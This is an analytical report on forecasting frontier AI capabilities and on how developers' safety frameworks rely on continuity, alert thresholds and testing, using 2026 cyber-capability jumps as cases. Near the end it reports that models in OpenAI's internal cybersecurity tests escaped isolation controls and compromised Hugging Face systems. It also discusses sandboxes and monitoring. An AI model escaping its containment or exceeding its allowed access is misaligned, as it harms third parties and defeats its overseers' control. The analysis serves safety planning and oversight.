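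Sceptics doubted that there had been a leap at all. Mythos Preview's score was about on trend on CyberGym, where a model reads a description of a known flaw and has to make the software crash. Some people also pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of tests and that its release had caused no disaster. Epoch AI answers both points convincingly. CyberGym and several of the other tests were nearly saturated, so even a much better model could score only slightly higher. Some of the comparisons also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The April version did clearly better than GPT-5.5 on newer, harder tests.

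The sceptics have a much better case on finding flaws than on exploiting them. The number of serious flaws on public record at 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, and an earlier model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE says some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

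Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software that its developers had already scanned with several AI tools. It also raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was any better at finding problems than the earlier tools. One heavily checked project isn't enough to judge how the model does elsewhere. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers but noted that it had found no entirely new types of flaw. Epoch AI concludes that the model clearly got much better at writing exploits, but may have improved at finding flaws mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

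Size may also explain some of the gap. A trend over time reflects models of ordinary size for their date, so a developer that trains an unusually large one should expect it to score above the trend. If so, the cyber skills may have been roughly what the extra compute should produce. This explanation is reasonable, and Anthropic could have used it beforehand because it knew what it was training, unlike outsiders who had only release dates and scores. Nobody appears to have published a forecast, based on size or anything else, of when a model would start writing browser exploits reliably.

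The restricted release gave outsiders a different sort of warning. Bogaart and colleagues report that by November an openly available model, GLM 5.3, had built working exploits for six versions of Firefox in a controlled test by Epoch AI, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The test differed from Anthropic's, so the results aren't directly comparable. But software companies had known for about seven months that the best model could build such exploits before they learned that anyone could download a model that did. They had that time because Anthropic disclosed the ability and held the model back, though a developer could have chosen to do neither.

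### Errors of trend, threshold and measure

These misses have different causes, so a fix for one may not help with another. Their sizes are easiest to compare on the time horizon, because any error there can be converted into months.

Cotra's January forecast was wrong about the trend because she gave too much weight to the slower of two plausible doubling times, although she knew the starting point and the measure. Anyone who extended the index before reasoning models arrived would have made a larger mistake of the same type. Such errors grow the further ahead a forecast goes, and new data reveal them fairly quickly, as when Cotra changed her mind after one new model.

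A forecaster can also be right about the trend but wrong about the threshold, and for time horizons the trend is now the more certain of the two. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could all be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, that factor would move the date of reaching any given horizon by about four months in either direction. Testing more models wouldn't reduce this error, because it comes from the human completion times.

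The largest discrepancy comes from the choice of measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon implied by benchmark scores was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about a year and a half at the current pace. The real delay could be longer, because Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied.

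The comparison is rough. Naam converted scores on the Epoch index into time horizons instead of using METR's direct measurements, and acknowledges the objection that some tasks inside companies may be impossible for any model. But Hong (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, after Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

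Popular measures have overstated what models can do in ordinary office work, but they understated what models could do with exploits in early 2026. The gap between measure and ability can differ even between two skills of the same model. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 164 on its software index. If both scales move at the general pace of 14 points a year, its software skills are five months behind its mathematics. A forecaster interested in one ability therefore can't correct for the choice of measure by adding a fixed margin, because even the direction of the error depends on the ability.

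## How AI developers' safety plans rely on continuity

Companies that train frontier models have to plan their safety work without knowing what the next model will be able to do. Preparing for every conceivable ability would take too many resources, so they prepare for a model somewhat stronger than the last one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind considers this reasonable. The paper assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps.

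The premise doesn't limit how fast capabilities rise in calendar time. If AI systems took over much of AI research, several years of progress might happen in one, but Shah and colleagues would still call that continuous because the research effort had grown too. They also expect AI to speed up safety work, so less time need not mean less preparation. That is plausible for writing monitoring software, but much less so for trials with human volunteers, which take months however much AI help researchers have.

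If approximate continuity holds, a developer can plan for the abilities it expects over the next few increases in scale and leave stronger ones for later. For example, it can improve its detection of misuse before models become good at hacking, and strengthen its sealed-off test environments before any model can copy itself out of them. It can also try its safety methods on today's models and correct mistakes as they appear. Shah and colleagues say that less predictable progress requires wider safety margins, and that at the extreme adequate protection would be impractical for any developer. This explains why developers need continuity, but it isn't evidence that continuity holds.

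### The evidence for approximate continuity

Shah and colleagues first argue from the history of technology. When many people work to improve something, the work divides into many smaller problems, and solving one rarely transforms the whole because the others still limit it. They cite a search of historical records by Grace and colleagues, which found several cases where a technology gained more than a century's worth of progress at once. Such cases were rare given how broad the search was.

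They also point out that scores on broad benchmarks have risen fairly predictably. Their evidence includes a 2024 study by Owen, which extrapolated such scores across a tenfold increase in compute with errors of up to 20 percentage points. That is a loose standard of predictability, since a score forecast at 40% could turn out to be 20% or 60%. These scores are also averages, so they can hide a jump in a single ability.

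On single tasks, they found that most reported jumps were smaller than 50 points, and that only a few took a model family from about chance to over 90%. These included GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect. Both jumps followed a roughly tenfold increase in training compute, a bigger step than developers usually take between models. This is good evidence that jumps from failure to near-perfection are rare, provided developers keep increasing compute in small steps.

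Finally, they consider reasons future AI capabilities might jump even if past ones did not. They find it most convincing that some level of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities at once. They reply that other technologies also have thresholds, yet large jumps are still rare. But this reply relies on their historical argument, so it would not reassure anyone who thinks AI differs from earlier technologies.

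Shah and colleagues acknowledge their argument's weakest point. Even if a smoother metric could have predicted past jumps, they write, it is unclear whether that supports their premise. People usually care about the all-or-nothing score, and researchers may show hindsight bias by identifying the smooth metric only after the jump. They still judge the evidence for approximate continuity to be "relatively robust". That seems fair for general capability, but safety plans are tied to particular abilities, such as helping with a biological weapon, and the evidence that those improve continuously is much weaker.

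### Tolerable surprises and the events of 2026

Approximate continuity allows for some surprises. Shah and colleagues say developers can cope with sudden improvements that are not too large, too frequent or too general. The events of 2026 give some reason to doubt that each of these conditions holds.

A jump is too large if a model goes from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step. Claude Mythos Preview's jump in writing browser exploits was probably not too large by this standard, because the previous model had occasionally succeeded. But reliability matters less when an attacker can check the result and try again. A model that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Shah and colleagues emphasise reliability because the harms that worry them most require complex plans. Reliability does matter in an operation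 where one mistake would expose the attacker.

The condition about generality assumes that if only one skill improves, a lack of other skills will still prevent most real harm. This fails if the improved skill was the one holding the model back. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a model succeeds at four of them 90% of the time and at the fifth 1% of the time. It completes the attack 0.7% of the time. If only its success rate on the fifth step rises to 90%, it completes the attack 59% of the time. A narrow jump is therefore least dangerous when models lack many of the necessary skills, and this becomes less common as models improve.

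The frequency condition depends on how many emergencies a company can handle. Four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed this. With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for abilities at the lower High level, but during development for Critical ones.

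Some of those safeguards were not in place. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of Astra and partly because of a security incident. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads had not yet moved to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays". Two such emergencies within months are hard to describe as rare, although the company could bear the cost and Astra was not a complete surprise, because Mythos Preview had already shown that these skills were within reach.

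None of this refutes approximate continuity, which is a claim about how capabilities grow relative to compute, data and research effort. METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed would fit that claim if those inputs had grown fast enough. Developers can check this from their own records, but outsiders mostly can't, so they have little way to tell a jump from a rapid but continuous rise.

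### How early-warning tests work

AI developers' safety plans assume that capabilities improve continuously, so that tests can give warning before a model becomes dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that most of the twelve company policies it compares define dangerous capability levels and check test results against them. Since nobody can safely test whether a model would help carry out a real attack, developers use a proxy, such as breaking into a practice network. They set an alert level below the dangerous level, and the gap between the two has to be larger than any progress that could happen before they run the next test and put safeguards in place.

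Suppose a developer tests every six months and needs three months to install safeguards. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alert level, and the developer learns of the problem only at the next test. The gap must then cover nine months of growth:

| Doubling time of the measured ability | Growth in nine months | Highest safe alert level, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
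| 9 months | 2 times | 50% |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 35% |
| 4.5 months | 4 times | 25% |
| 3 months | 8 times | 12.5% |

If the ability has doubled every six months on average, an alert level set at 35% of the dangerous level looks safe. But if growth speeds up to a doubling every three months, a model that tests just below the alert level will reach the dangerous level in four and a half months, six weeks before the next test. The developer therefore has to base the gap between the two levels on the fastest plausible growth. If the proxy could also understate the ability by a factor of two, the alert level has to fall to about 6%.

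A low alert level can also trigger safeguards too early. At the usual pace, models reach an alert level of 12.5% about 18 months before they become dangerous. The developer may then spend a year on safeguards it doesn't yet need, or raise the level and lose the protection. If the ability can jump, no gap between the alert level and the dangerous level is wide enough, because any gap is based on an assumed limit to growth between tests.

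A developer can also schedule tests by how much compute it uses. If it doubles its spending on compute, the tests come sooner without anyone having to notice that progress has sped up. But compute doesn't reflect gains from better prompting or tools, so the schedule also needs a maximum time between tests.

### What changed in the companies' frameworks

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between its models and a dangerous level of capability. Effective compute measures an improvement by the extra training compute that would have produced it. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that its tests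 in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. Unable to measure the buffer, the company relied on continuity, judging the risk to be minimal while "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale". It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required full retesting of a model once it had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in compute, or once six months of new elicitation methods had accumulated. Testers also had to forecast informally how results would change before the next round of tests.

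In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models, and no longer specifies in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At the recent pace of doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons grow 3.2-fold between reports six months apart, compared with 1.8-fold at the earlier pace of doubling every seven months.

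Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite show how early warning worked in practice. Anthropic (2026) found its preset levels "far more ambiguous" than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a laboratory trial to find out, but those results were also ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. The company applied stricter safeguards without waiting for certainty, which is a sensible response to an uncertain warning. However, the uncertainty made it harder to persuade others to act.

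One of Anthropic's thresholds now covers AI that can replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the rate of general progress that plausibly comes largely from automated research. Anthropic has revised the definition more than once and says it has been hard to pin down. METR's estimate of the recent speed-up is too uncertain to show whether the rate has doubled, and METR may have used a different baseline from Anthropic's.

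Google DeepMind's wording has stayed closer to the original idea of early warning. In its first framework, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to test often enough to "have notice before that threshold is reached". Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds that should show when a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. The company may test more often or move those thresholds if progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. That is the right response to faster progress, but the framework doesn't state the buffer's size, so outsiders can't judge whether it is wide enough.

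In April 2026 Google DeepMind also added "tracked" levels below some of its critical levels, to catch less severe risks earlier. The tracked levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. Cyberattacks have a critical level with an alert threshold but no tracked level, although Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview ten days earlier.

Early warning clearly worked for OpenAI in biology. OpenAI later recalled that in June 2025, while its models were still approaching the High level for biology, it described the safeguards it was preparing. It had less time to prepare for Astra's cyber skills. In August 2026 the company said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework, and in September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any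 frontier reinforcement learning run. It added that rigorous safety arguments are harder to make for AI than for aviation because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

Outsiders still depend heavily on what the companies report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of Google's latest framework, likewise criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

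### Gains discovered after release

Even if progress from training were perfectly smooth, a model could become more capable overnight because someone found a better way to use it. The standard example is step-by-step prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. Shah and colleagues note that this technique helps only once models reach a certain size. Someone who tried it on small models could have concluded it was useless.

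A company can test a new technique before adding it to its own products. But if outsiders discover one that works through ordinary access to a model, many users may suddenly gain abilities that nobody has tested for safety, which Shah and colleagues call "potentially destabilizing". A technique equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute would immediately use up most of a sixfold buffer for every copy of the model already in use. The company could add safeguards to models on its own servers, but it couldn't recall copies that people had downloaded.

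AI companies try to allow for improvements made after a model is tested. Google DeepMind's framework calls for tests with the tools and extra computing power that users are likely to add. Anthropic's 2025 policy included headroom for later improvements, but required testers to show only that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible techniques. That wording excludes the surprises most relevant to whether sudden gains are predictable. Tests can also miss known techniques. When Anthropic reviewed its early tests, it found that some had omitted step-by-step prompting or choosing the best of several answers.

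### Abilities that nobody tested

An alert level works only for an ability that someone has thought to measure, and the companies don't fully agree on which abilities to track. Google DeepMind has a critical level for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025. Anthropic's policy that year left persuasion out because the company thought researchers didn't yet understand it well enough.

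Cyber skills show why it matters which abilities have thresholds. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed them as abilities to watch but defined no threshold, and none of the four thresholds in its July 2026 policy covers cyberattacks. Even without a threshold, the company tested these skills and restricted Mythos Preview because of what it found. But it had no preset alert level against which it could have measured its models' progress months earlier.

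The 2025 policy also required a compelling case that Anthropic had not overlooked any substantial threat. This encourages a careful search, but nobody can prove that a list of possible dangers is complete. Shah and colleagues suggest releasing models gradually, since many users together will probably notice abilities the developer missed. That works best for abilities that are harmless to discover in public, because an attacker who finds a new way to misuse a model has reason to keep it secret.

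### Limiting harm without prediction

A developer may not need to predict a jump if it can detect the new ability before anyone uses it to cause harm. It can test a model repeatedly during training, give it to a few trusted users, and widen access only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sealed-off environments during research, close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse after release. The developers of Mythos Preview and Astra both recognised the danger before general release, which supports this approach.

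Constant checking is expensive but feasible. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes.

Testing can also cause harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A staged release would not have prevented this, because the models had not yet been released. Google DeepMind's framework requires protections against misuse only before external release, although it requires the model to be stored securely earlier. Developers need containment ready before a dangerous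 ability appears, so they still have to anticipate it to some degree.

The approach also depends on how good the tests are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration in capabilities by 2030 as all plausible. It says that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and that tests before release do not reliably show how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. If so, a developer can't simply replace forecasts with tests, because the tests may miss a dangerous ability the model already has.

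When a warning comes late, a developer can still gain time by pausing, as OpenAI did in August, but it loses ground to any competitors that continue. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to halt the training of sufficiently capable models until the required security was in place. Its 2026 policy requires a delay only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors or strong evidence that they are all taking adequate precautions.
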